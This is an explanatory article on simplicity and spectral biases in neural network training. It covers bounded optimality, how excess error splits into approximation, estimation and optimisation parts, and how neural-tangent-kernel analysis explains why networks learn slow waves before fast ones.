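# Simplicity and spectral biases of gradient descent, and whether trained networks are the best their architecture allows

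## What it means for a trained network to be the best its architecture allows

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input such as the pixels of a photograph, passes it through layers of multiplication and addition, and produces an output such as the label "cat". The network's architecture is the number of layers, their widths, and how they are connected. It stays fixed while training sets the weights. The same architecture can compute different functions with different weights, and learning theorists call the set of all these functions the hypothesis class.

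The hypothesis class is usually very large. Given enough units, many standard architectures can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes, but training tends to return functions that vary slowly, are simple by some other standard, or lie near where training began. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) notes that one might hope such expressive networks would learn the more sophisticated patterns in their data. Simplicity bias is a preference for simple functions, and spectral bias is the tendency to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. Both are inductive biases, meaning they make a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the data equally well.

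Simplicity bias is a popular explanation for why networks with far more weights than training examples still work on new inputs. But it can keep training from finding a better function that the architecture can represent. How much worse the trained network is, and whether that counts as a failure, depends on what "best" means.

### How training selects one function

The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It starts from random weights and repeats one small step many thousands of times. Each step takes a random batch of training examples, measures the network's error on them with a number called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

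$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of weights at step $t$, $\nabla L_{\text{batch}}$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This rule follows one path from one starting point, without searching the whole hypothesis class. When the network is large, many functions fit the training examples perfectly, and the path determines which one training produces.

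Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much the training path can affect the result. They trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and varied only the scale of the random starting weights. With a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, SGD fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Well-tuned SGD, with a larger learning rate, a penalty on large weights and artificially varied training images, reached 94.2%, and its accuracy no longer depended on the starting scale.

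So the weights that scored 58.6% were at least 35 points worse than other weights for the same kind of network. The best-in-class predictor is the member of the hypothesis class with the lowest expected loss on a named data distribution. The shortfall is how much worse the trained network does than this predictor. Nobody knows the best-in-class predictor for CIFAR-10. The 94.2% result only shows that it is at least that good, which is why cases with a known best function are useful.

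### Bounded optimality

The idea of being optimal within limits has a precise form in artificial intelligence. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, objected to the older ideal of perfect rationality, under which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Working out that action takes time, and the world does not wait. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the right move and lose on the clock. They proposed to stop asking for the best action and ask for the best program that a given machine can run:

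$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

$M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs it can run, $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments with a probability for each, and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$ in those environments. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs $l_{\text{opt}}$, a program in $\mathcal{L}_M$ with the highest $V$. Such a program always exists, even if nobody knows which one it is. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. That number is finite, so at least one of them has the best expected chess score under tournament conditions.

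A system can fall short of the standard even on a fast machine. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that reads addresses with neural networks of different speeds. The slower networks were more accurate, but the next letter could arrive before they finished. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, a well-chosen sequence of networks beat the best single network by about 7% without extra computing resources.

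For a trained network, the machine is the architecture, including the precision of its arithmetic, and a program is one setting of the weights. The environment is the distribution that supplies inputs and correct answers, and utility is the negative of the loss. Running time can mostly be ignored, because an ordinary feedforward network performs the same number of operations whatever its weights are. $l_{\text{opt}}$ is then the best-in-class predictor, and a network is bounded-optimal if its shortfall is zero.

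The definition does not include training. Russell and Subramanian handled learning separately, with a learner outside the agent that supplies it with decision rules. The learned rules may be worse than the best rules of the same running time by up to $\epsilon$, and the estimates of how good each rule is may be off by up to $\epsilon_q$, so that the agent arranges its rules badly. They proved that, with high probability, these errors reduce utility by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. The proof assumes that the learner gets close to the best rule in its class once it has enough examples, but there is no general guarantee that SGD on deep networks does this. Defining the machine instead as "this architecture, trained by SGD on this much data" would make many more trained networks optimal, but whether the learning rule belongs in the resource bound is disputed.

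Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) describe a method in which the researcher specifies the problem a mind has to solve, the operations available to it, and the resources each operation uses. The researcher then derives the strategy that best balances accuracy against resource use, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions where the two differ. For instance, taking the first acceptable option looks careless if comparing options takes no effort, but sensible if it takes a lot. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains that this approach treats limits on thinking as part of the optimisation problem, not as departures from rationality. Researchers have begun to extend it to training language models. When revising the assumptions, an analyst who adds constraints until the behaviour looks optimal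 has explained very little, so the constraints need independent evidence.

### Three sources of error

Bounded optimality says when a network has reached the best its architecture allows. It does not say why a network has missed. For that, the most useful tool comes from Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), who split a learner's excess error into three parts. Write $E(f)$ for the expected loss of a function $f$ on new data. Four functions matter:

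- $f^*$ is the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest expected loss of all, whether or not the architecture can represent it.
- $f^*_F$ is the best-in-class predictor for the hypothesis class $F$.
- $f_n$ is the member of $F$ with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples.
- $\tilde f_n$ is the function that training actually returns.

The excess error is then, on average over training sets,

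$$E(\tilde f_n) - E(f^*) = \underbrace{E(f^*_F) - E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{E(f_n) - E(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{E(\tilde f_n) - E(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Approximation error comes from the limits of the architecture. Estimation error arises because a finite sample is an imperfect guide to the distribution behind it. Optimisation error arises because training stops somewhere other than the best fit to the sample. As an invented example, take a network that sorts photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous:

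| Predictor | Error rate on new photographs | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 5% | |
| Best-in-class | 7% | 2 points (approximation) |
| Best fit to the training photographs | 16% | 9 points (estimation) |
| Returned by training | 17% | 1 point (optimisation) |

The excess error is 12 points. The shortfall is 10 points, the sum of the estimation and optimisation errors. It excludes the other 2 points because they come from the limits of what the architecture can represent.

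Bottou and Bousquet showed that driving optimisation error to zero can be a mistake. When computing time is scarcer than data, rough optimisation lets the learner process more examples, and the resulting drop in estimation error outweighs the added optimisation error. In their analysis of four gradient methods, the stochastic ones generalised best for a given amount of computing time, despite being the worst optimisers. The analysis covers models with a single minimum, a much simpler setting than a deep network.

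Simplicity bias can make a similar trade. Suppose a second training procedure, applied to the same mushroom network, only finds smooth functions. The best smooth function has an error rate of 9%, and the procedure returns one with 11%. The 9% is 2 points above the best-in-class predictor's error rate, and this gap is a kind of optimisation error because the search never reaches that predictor. But fewer of the functions it can reach fit the training photographs by luck, so the estimation error among them is 2 points instead of 9. The total shortfall drops from 10 points to 4, so a bias can bring a trained network closer to the best its architecture allows.

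The formula as written does not show this trade, because its estimation term depends only on the hypothesis class and the sample. That term stays at 9 points for the second procedure, and the optimisation term becomes minus 5. Bottou and Bousquet also assume, for simplicity, that $f_n$ is unique. In a large network, many functions fit the training data perfectly and differ on new data, so the division between estimation and optimisation error depends on which of them one calls $f_n$, though the shortfall itself does not.

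A bias toward smooth functions can also increase the total error. If edibility depended on fine markings that no smooth function could pick up, the best smooth function might have an error rate of 25%, and the bias would add far more error than it removed. Estimation error shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the error from functions that training never reaches stays the same, so a bias that helps with a thousand photographs may hurt with a million.

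### What counts as simple

So far "simple" has meant "smooth", but researchers use the word for several different properties. In a literature review, Das and colleagues describe the technical notions as not equivalent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, say that the field still lacks a broadly applicable measure. Researchers mostly use five notions.

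The first is low frequency. Mathematicians can write a function as a sum of waves, and on this measure a function is simple if slow waves carry most of it. For inputs made of bits, the counterpart is low sensitivity. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, use the standard definition, which counts how many single-bit flips would change the output at a given input $x$:

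$$s(f,x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right]$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. Averaging over inputs gives the sensitivity of the whole function. These two measures largely agree. Low average sensitivity corresponds to low frequency in the version of wave analysis that applies to bits, so *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) treats a low-sensitivity bias as the counterpart, for models that read sequences, of spectral bias. Sensitivity measures also rise and fall with the depth of the decision tree needed to compute a function, according to *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022).

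The rank of a weight matrix is roughly the number of independent input directions it passes on. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies gradient descent from very small starting weights, where training can stall at a series of plateaus. All layers have rank one in the direction that leads off the first plateau, and training moves on to richer solutions only if the current one cannot fit the data.

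Judged by linear separability, a feature is simple if one flat cut separates the classes and complex if the boundary has to form several slabs. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) uses this contrast. Researchers sometimes carry results from one notion of simplicity to another. For example, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites a theorem about flat and slab-shaped boundaries to explain why image networks rely on a few low-frequency components. That may be right, but it needs an argument, because linear separability and low frequency are different properties.

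Under the last notion, a function is simple if it has a short description. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind common file compressors.

The parity function, which computes whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, shows how much these notions can differ.

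| Measure | A function is simple when | Verdict on parity of *n* bits |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | slow waves carry most of it | complex: it consists entirely of the highest frequency |
| Sensitivity | few single-bit flips change the output | complex: all *n* flips do |
| Linear separability | one flat cut separates the classes | complex: no such cut exists |
| Rank | low-rank weight matrices can compute it | simple: every hidden unit can read the same sum of the bits |
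| Description length | a short program computes it | simple: count the ones and check for oddness |

The disagreement also runs in the other direction. Hahn and colleagues point out that some low-sensitivity functions cannot be computed by any program. Even sensitivity alone can give conflicting results, depending on whether it is averaged over all inputs or examined at individual ones. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) studies transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It proves that, for long inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with at least one input where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The function FIRST, which returns the first bit, has no such input, and the theory predicts that transformers should be effectively unable to learn it. Yet FIRST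 has an average sensitivity of only 1 and can be described in a few words.

Zhang and colleagues offer a more general measure. They fit a polynomial to a network's output along straight lines between pairs of data points and score how much of the fit comes from high-degree terms. Across 27 training configurations of one image network, this score tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than the size of the weights or the sharpness of the loss around the solution did. The score still measures how much the output bends, so it is closer to frequency than to description length. Testing the claim that networks prefer simple functions requires specifying which measure of simplicity is meant.

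### Simplicity as description length

Description length has one advantage over the other measures: it puts the complexity of a function and its errors in the same unit. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use this to predict when a learner will give up a simple rule for a better one. Imagine sending the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs. One way is to send a model first, and then send the labels in a code built from the model's predictions. A label to which the model gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a confident correct prediction is nearly free and a coin toss costs one bit. The total for $N$ examples is

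$$J(p, D_N) = L(p) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D_N} -\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model. Some of the second term is unavoidable, because labels may be partly random. Taking the average over datasets and dropping the unavoidable part leaves

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that come from using the model instead of the true probabilities. The model cost is paid once, while the data cost grows with every example. A complex model therefore overtakes a simple one when

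$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}$$

If a simple model takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.30 bits per label, and a complex one takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05, the simple model gives the shorter total message until there are 3,600 examples, even though it predicts worse. Beyond that, the complex model gives the shorter message. With unlimited data, the shortest message uses the best predictor in the class.

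This is the same trade-off between search and estimation, with the amount of data made explicit. Marty and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the theory, which is that $L$ depends on the learner, because knowledge built into the learning algorithm gives some models shorter descriptions. If "short" just meant "whatever this learner picks first", no result could contradict the theory. It makes testable predictions only if researchers estimate $L$ separately from the choices they want to explain, which Marty and colleagues do with a technique called prequential coding.

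### Questions to ask of an apparent shortfall

A trained network falls short of the best its architecture allows only if the same network can represent a better function. If it cannot, the gap is approximation error, and the trained network may be bounded-optimal. The strongest evidence that it can is an explicit setting of the weights, and the next best is another training run of the same architecture that does better. General statements about an architecture are weaker evidence. For example, Hahn and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads its input one symbol at a time, to fit functions of up to 15 bits, and after 100,000 steps it did little better than chance on the most sensitive ones. LSTMs can express parity, but that does not show that this one, with 128 hidden units, could represent an arbitrary function of 15 bits. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification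 Tasks* (2025) addresses the same concern by measuring bias as the share of a network's responsiveness that falls on low-frequency parts of an image, so that a weak network is not mistaken for a biased one.

A trained network can fall far short of the best function its architecture allows on one distribution and not at all on another. Marty and colleagues use the example of classifying birds as water birds or land birds from photographs in which water birds usually appear against water. The background is a shortcut feature, meaning that it is easy to use and predictive in training but unreliable elsewhere. A network that ignores the background does better on a photograph of a duck in a field than one that relies on it. On photographs like those in the training set, however, the background helps predict the label, and the Bayes-optimal predictor may use it. The three-part split above assumes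 that training and test data come from the same source, so it does not cover a loss caused by a change of distribution.

Finding which change closes the gap between a trained network and the best its architecture allows helps identify the cause. If more data closes it, that points to estimation error. If longer training is enough, the search was unfinished. If a different optimiser succeeds on the same data and loss, the cause lies in how SGD searches. If only a different objective works, the original loss may not have favoured the better function. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Das and colleagues extended low-learning-rate SGD to 5,000 passes through the data, and the 26-point spread barely changed. Replacing SGD with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, cut it to 4.3 points. A larger learning rate combined with a penalty on large weights cut it to 0.3, but the penalty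 also changes the objective, so this result alone can't show whether the improvement came from the search or the new objective.

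## Fitting a sum of sine waves: slow waves are learned first

A sum of sine waves makes a good first test because the researcher chooses the waves and so knows the right output at every point. At any stage of training, the researcher can use a Fourier transform, which splits a curve into waves of different frequencies, to measure how much of each wave the network has learned.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, ran this test and coined the term spectral bias. Their target was

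$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} A_i \sin(2\pi k_i x + \varphi_i)$$

with frequencies $k_i$ of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between $x=0$ and $x=1$. All ten waves had the same height $A_i$ and a random phase $\varphi_i$. The network had six layers of 256 ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. It saw 200 evenly spaced points and took 80,000 steps with the Adam optimiser. Every step used all 200 points, because the researchers did not want the randomness of small batches to affect the result. On average over ten runs, the network fitted the slowest waves first and then worked its way up.

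They then made the fast waves taller, with heights rising from 0.1 for the slowest to 1 for the fastest. The network still learned the slow waves first, even though the fastest wave now contributed 100 times as much to the squared error as the slowest.

Within weeks, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, independently reported the same effect, which they called the frequency principle. One of their targets was $\sin x + 2\sin 3x + 3\sin 5x$, rounded to the nearest multiple of 2 so that it looked like a staircase. Here too the fastest wave was the tallest, and the network still learned it last. The order was the same in networks with one to tens of hidden layers, with two kinds of unit and with three optimisers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, extended the finding to VGG16, a large image classifier. They also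 pointed out that many standard iterative methods in scientific computing remove fast errors first, so fitting slow waves first is not a general property of iterative methods.

The network in the first experiment can fit its 200 points exactly. One hidden layer of ReLU units can join the points with straight lines, using one unit for each of the 199 segments, and the remaining layers can pass the result through unchanged. The lowest possible loss on those points is therefore zero, so the shortfall is whatever loss remains after training.

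### Why slow waves come first in a wide network

The order makes sense once one follows a single training step. Take training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct outputs $y_j$, and let $e_j = f(x_j) - y_j$ be the network's error at each point. If the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j e_j^2$, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\eta \sum_j e_j \, \nabla_w f(x_j)$$

The new weights give new outputs. For a small step, the output at $x_i$ moves by

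$$\Delta f(x_i) = -\eta \sum_j \Theta(x_i, x_j)\, e_j, \qquad \Theta(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x')$$

$\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a step that corrects the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$. In an ordinary network $\Theta$ changes as the weights do, but *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) showed that in the limit of infinite width it stays constant, so it determines the whole course of training.

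Think of $\Theta$ as a table with one number for each pair of training points. Some patterns of error keep their shape when $\Theta$ acts on them and only change in size. These patterns are the kernel's eigenfunctions, and the factor by which pattern $i$ changes is its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. If $c_i(t)$ is the amount of pattern $i$ left in the error after $t$ steps, every step multiplies it by the same number:

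$$c_i(t) = (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^t \, c_i(0) \approx e^{-\eta\lambda_i t} \, c_i(0)$$

Each pattern shrinks exponentially at its own rate, independently of the others. Raising the learning rate helps only up to a point, because a pattern with $\eta\lambda_i$ above 2 grows. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, conclude that pattern $i$ needs on the order of $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_i$ steps. A wide spread of eigenvalues therefore slows training, whatever their absolute size.

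The spread can be large even on easy data. *Neural Tangent Kernel* reports top three eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078 for a network with layers 10,000 units wide and a batch of 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The first belongs to a pattern that is almost the same for every image, so gradient descent corrects the network's average output about 42 times faster than it learns the next pattern.

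Fast waves have small eigenvalues because similar inputs produce similar gradients, so a step that raises the output at one point also raises it at nearby points. To correct a slow wave, neighbouring points all have to move the same way, and their pushes add up. Points half a cycle apart have to move in opposite directions, and in a fast wave they are close enough together that their pushes largely cancel.

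There is a precise version for evenly spread data and a kernel that depends only on the distance $u$ between two inputs. Applying such a kernel is a convolution, a kind of moving average. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral methods*, describe the rule that makes convolutions easy to analyse, which is that a convolution multiplies each wave by the kernel's own content at that frequency. The eigenfunctions are therefore waves, and the eigenvalue at frequency $\omega$ is

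$$\lambda(\omega) \propto \int \Theta(u) \cos(\omega u)\, du$$

A smooth kernel contains little of any fast wave, so $\lambda$ falls as $\omega$ rises. For the kernel $e^{-|u|}$, which has a sharp peak, the integral is $2/(1+\omega^2)$, which falls roughly as $1/\omega^2$ when $\omega$ is large. For the smooth bell curve $e^{-u^2/2}$, the integral is proportional to $e^{-\omega^2/2}$, which falls far faster.

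The smoothness comes from the activation functions that the network's units apply to their inputs. Xu and colleagues trace the frequency principle to the regularity of common activation functions, and *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) makes the same link for deep networks in general.

Learning time also depends on the number of input dimensions. For inputs on a sphere, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) estimates that learning time grows roughly as $k^d$, where $k$ is the frequency and $d$ the dimension. Doubling the frequency would then make learning about four times slower when $d = 2$ and about a thousand times slower when $d = 10$.

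Suppose that $\lambda$ falls as the square of frequency, and that a network learns 99% of the 5-cycle wave in 1,000 steps. A wave ten times faster has an eigenvalue 100 times smaller, so it needs 100,000 steps to get equally far. The formula gives the following for ten waves of equal height, starting from a network that outputs zero everywhere:

| Wave | Steps to learn 99% | Missing after 1,000 steps | Missing after 10,000 | Missing after 100,000 |
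|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cycles | 1,000 | 1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10 cycles | 4,000 | 32% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 25 cycles | 25,000 | 83% | 16% | under 0.01% |
| 50 cycles | 100,000 | 95% | 63% | 1% |
| Squared error, all ten waves | | 60% | 12% | 0.001% |

These figures illustrate the theory and do not reproduce the experiment, which trained a finite-width network with Adam. According to *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026), kernel analyses establish that the bias exists and how severe it is, but they describe a fixed kernel and give little guidance on how to change a network of realistic width. The proofs also cover fewer cases than the observations. The first proofs covered two-layer networks with uniformly distributed inputs, and later work extended them to uneven distributions, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design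 Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025).

### Learned late and never learned

In the example, the shortfall is 60%, 12% or 0.001% of the starting error, depending only on when training stops. The error in any wave with an eigenvalue above zero shrinks towards zero if training lasts long enough, so the size of the shortfall is only defined for a given number of steps. The error left in a wave that the network learns late is therefore due to unfinished optimisation. Rahaman and colleagues did train a network to convergence on waves of 10 to 50 cycles.

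When they nudged that network's trained weights in random directions, the fast waves faded much sooner than the slow ones. They take this to mean that a fast wave requires weights that are finely tuned to one another, and that such settings fill only a small part of the space of possible weights.

Other waves are never learned, however long training continues, sometimes because the architecture cannot represent them. For example, suppose a network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units and no constant terms, and takes the coordinates of points on a circle as input. Since $\max(0,z) = (z + |z|)/2$, it can compute only a linear function plus a function that takes the same value at opposite points. A wave with three cycles around the circle has opposite signs at opposite points and is not linear, so no weights can produce it. Adding constant terms removes this approximation error.

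A network can also miss a wave because the data points are too far apart to distinguish it from a slower one. On points spaced 1/200 apart, a wave of 210 cycles takes the same values as a wave of 10 cycles. If the target contains the faster wave, gradient descent will still settle on the slower one, and more training on those points cannot correct the mistake. Xu and colleagues therefore predicted that a network will do badly on new inputs when its target has a strong wave too fast for the sample to capture. More data would fix this, so it is estimation error, though the bias toward slow waves determines which wave the network learns.

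The smooth function that a network learns is sometimes the correct one. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied physical systems that look the same at every scale. They trained small networks to find these systems' correlation functions, which describe how strongly fluctuations at different points are linked. They gave the networks a symmetry equation, the function's behaviour near one end of its range, and its value at a single point. Infinitely many functions meet those conditions exactly, but the networks came within a few per cent of the known physical answers, apparently because the physical functions are among the smoothest candidates.

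The starting weights can also permanently affect the function a network learns. Xu and colleagues trained the same network from small starting weights, which made its initial output flat, and from weights 100 times larger, which made it fluctuate wildly. Both versions fitted the training points. The one that started flat also did well between those points, while the other kept its initial fluctuations there because fitting the data did not require removing them.

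When the labels contain noise, learning fast waves late can help. Xu and colleagues sampled a rounded sine wave at 300 points and added random noise. The error on new points fell at first, then rose as the network began to fit the fast part of the noise. Rahaman and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added an artificial wave to the labels of handwritten digits. If the wave was fast, the network reached its best score on new digits before it had learned the wave, and making the wave taller hardly lowered that score. A slow wave lowered it substantially. In both experiments, training longer reduced the optimisation error but increased the estimation error by more.

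### Changing the order and the speed

One way to make fast waves easier is to change how the input reaches the network. Fourier features replace the number $x$ with a list of waves at frequencies that the designer picks:

$$\gamma(x) = (\sin \omega_1 x, \cos \omega_1 x, \dots, \sin \omega_m x, \cos \omega_m x)$$

A target that oscillates quickly in $x$ can be a slowly varying function of this list. The kernel that measures the similarity of two encoded inputs is $\gamma(x)\cdot\gamma(x') = \sum_j \cos \omega_j(x - x')$, which depends only on the distance between $x$ and $x'$ and contains exactly the chosen frequencies. *Dimension expansion for simulation-efficient nanophotonic neural networks* (2026) credits Tancik and colleagues with showing that the network's tangent kernel then depends approximately only on this distance, and that the encoding controls the kernel's range of frequencies.

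The effect is easy to see when a network memorises a photograph by mapping each pixel's position to its colour. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) reproduces an example in which a network given raw positions produces a blurry picture, while one given Fourier features of those positions recovers the fine detail.

The shape of the data can also weaken the bias, even if nobody intends it to. Rahaman and colleagues placed their sum of sine waves along a closed, flower-shaped curve in the plane, and the bias weakened as they added petals. A path that winds in and out crosses the same region many times, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the path.

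The activation function sets the smoothness of the kernel. Ghosh and colleagues got their good results with smooth activations and found that ReLU units, which have a corner at zero, gave rougher functions and worse answers. Designers who want fine detail can instead use units that compute a sine. The lecture notes show such networks capturing more detail in three-dimensional shapes than ReLU networks do.

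All of these remedies except bending the data alter the network itself or what it reads, and so may also change which functions it can represent. A cleaner test keeps the network, data and loss the same and changes only the rule for updating the weights. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, did this. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix that lengthens the step in directions where progress is slow:

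$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, M^{-1} \nabla L(w_t)$$

Let $J$ be the table of slopes of every training output with respect to every weight, so that the neural tangent kernel is $JJ^T$. The Levenberg–Marquardt method uses $M = J^TJ + \mu I$, where $\mu$ is a damping constant. In the wide-network limit, the rate at which pattern $i$ shrinks changes from $\lambda_i$ to

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \mu}$$

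If two waves have eigenvalues of 100 and 1, gradient descent shrinks the first 100 times as fast as the second. With $\mu = 1$, the rates are instead 0.99 and 0.5, so the first shrinks only about twice as fast. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the method becomes Gauss–Newton and shrinks every pattern at the same rate, except those whose eigenvalues fall below a numerical cutoff. Those patterns, usually the highest-frequency ones, do not shrink at all.

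Jiang and colleagues checked this by training a small two-layer network on a sum of three sine waves sampled at 100 points. Under SGD, the slow components of the error fell much sooner than the fast ones. Under Gauss–Newton, the first ten frequencies fell almost together, and the result under Levenberg–Marquardt was in between. A fixed number of steps therefore does not by itself cause the bias, since the network can learn the fast waves in the same number of steps under a different update rule. But each Gauss–Newton or Levenberg–Marquardt step takes more computation than an SGD step because it requires solving a large system of equations, so a limit on total computing time could still favour gradient descent.

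The even progress lasted only while the network stayed close to its fixed-kernel behaviour, and removing the bias lowered the final accuracy in some of their experiments. On handwritten digits, Levenberg–Marquardt began to do well on new images sooner than ordinary training but ended with lower accuracy. Running it for 2,000 steps and then switching to AdamW, a variant of Adam, recovered the lost accuracy. On modular addition, in which the model adds two numbers and keeps the remainder, a transformer trained with a version of Gauss–Newton stalled at 45% accuracy on held-out sums, while Adam reached 100%. A method that learns every frequency at the same pace can therefore fit the training points and still end up further from the best function overall.

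### Low frequencies or dominant patterns in the data

The patterns with large eigenvalues are slow waves when the data is evenly spread and the kernel is smooth, but the derivation above does not require these conditions. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) accordingly defines the bias through the eigenfunctions of a general operator, with ordinary sine waves as one example.

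Combette and colleagues argue that learning low frequencies first is a special case. They studied infinitely wide and infinitely deep networks, with starting weights chosen so that differences between inputs survive through many layers. In that limit, the neural tangent kernel becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs. For inputs of moderate size, this correlation is close to the correlation between the inputs themselves. The network therefore learns fastest along the principal modes of the dataset, the patterns that account for most of the variation among its inputs.

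To show the difference, they worked out what happens with Fourier features whose frequencies cluster around a chosen value $\omega_0$ with spread $\sigma$. The eigenvalue of a wave with frequency $\omega$ is then

$$\lambda(\omega) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(\omega-\omega_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + \exp\left(-\frac{(\omega+\omega_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If $\omega_0$ is zero, slow waves have the largest eigenvalues and are learned first, as usual. If $\omega_0$ is 20 and $\sigma$ is 5, the eigenvalue at frequency 20 is about 1,500 times the one at frequency zero, so the network should learn a wave of frequency 20 long before it learns the average height of the curve.

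The shifted example is a calculation, not a training run. The theory also assumes a kernel that never changes and smooth, bounded activations such as sine and tanh, which excludes ReLU. However, Combette and colleagues confirmed that the kernel matches the correlations in real networks 256 units wide and 128 layers deep.

Similar evidence comes from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions along with their weights. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that spectral bias returns in these networks when successive inputs in the data resemble each other.

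### Slow components in images of textures

When the data are photographs, "frequency" usually refers to the image, not the function the network computes. An image's low-frequency components are gradual changes in brightness or colour, such as shading, and its high-frequency components are fine grain. A network could respond to fine grain through a function that varies slowly as the pixels change, so spectral bias in the original sense does not imply that networks will ignore grain. The account in terms of dominant patterns may link the two kinds of frequency, because low-frequency components carry most of the variation in ordinary images.

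*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* measures how much accuracy networks lose by relying on these slow components in tasks where texture matters more than shape, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. The researchers split each image into components with a cosine transform, deleted the slowest few from both training and test images, and trained a new network from scratch. Accuracy rose on most of the texture tasks, by up to 10%, which suggests that the slow components were not the best guide to the label in those tasks.

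The clearest results come from the ground-type dataset, which has 40 classes and about 24,000 training images. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with six settings of SGD and six of Adam. With complete images, accuracy averaged 69.0% under SGD and 69.7% under Adam. Removing the four slowest components raised the averages to 76.8% and 76.4%, and accuracy improved in all 12 settings. On CIFAR-10, where the shape of an object identifies it, the largest gain was only 0.6 points.

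The losses were much larger when the test images differed from the training images. Fog, which adds a slowly varying haze to a picture, cut the accuracy of networks trained on complete texture images by up to 70%. Deleting the slow components from both the foggy images and the training set improved accuracy by up to 40%. In a separate collection of everyday photographs, where the training and test images had different kinds of background, deleting the slow components improved accuracy by up to 8%.

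Galaxy and satellite images were exceptions. Deletion lowered accuracy on the training distribution by about 1%, although it raised average accuracy on corrupted images by 3 to 7%. On fabrics, another exception, it lowered the accuracy of vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. The fabric pictures show people wearing the clothes, and the researchers think the strong background and body shapes are harder for transformers to ignore.

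These gains suggest a shortfall on the training distribution, but they do not measure it exactly, because the better result comes from a network plus a filter, and a ResNet-50 alone may not be able to reproduce that filter. It can probably come close, since a unit whose weights sum to zero does not respond to uniform brightness and responds only weakly to gradual changes.

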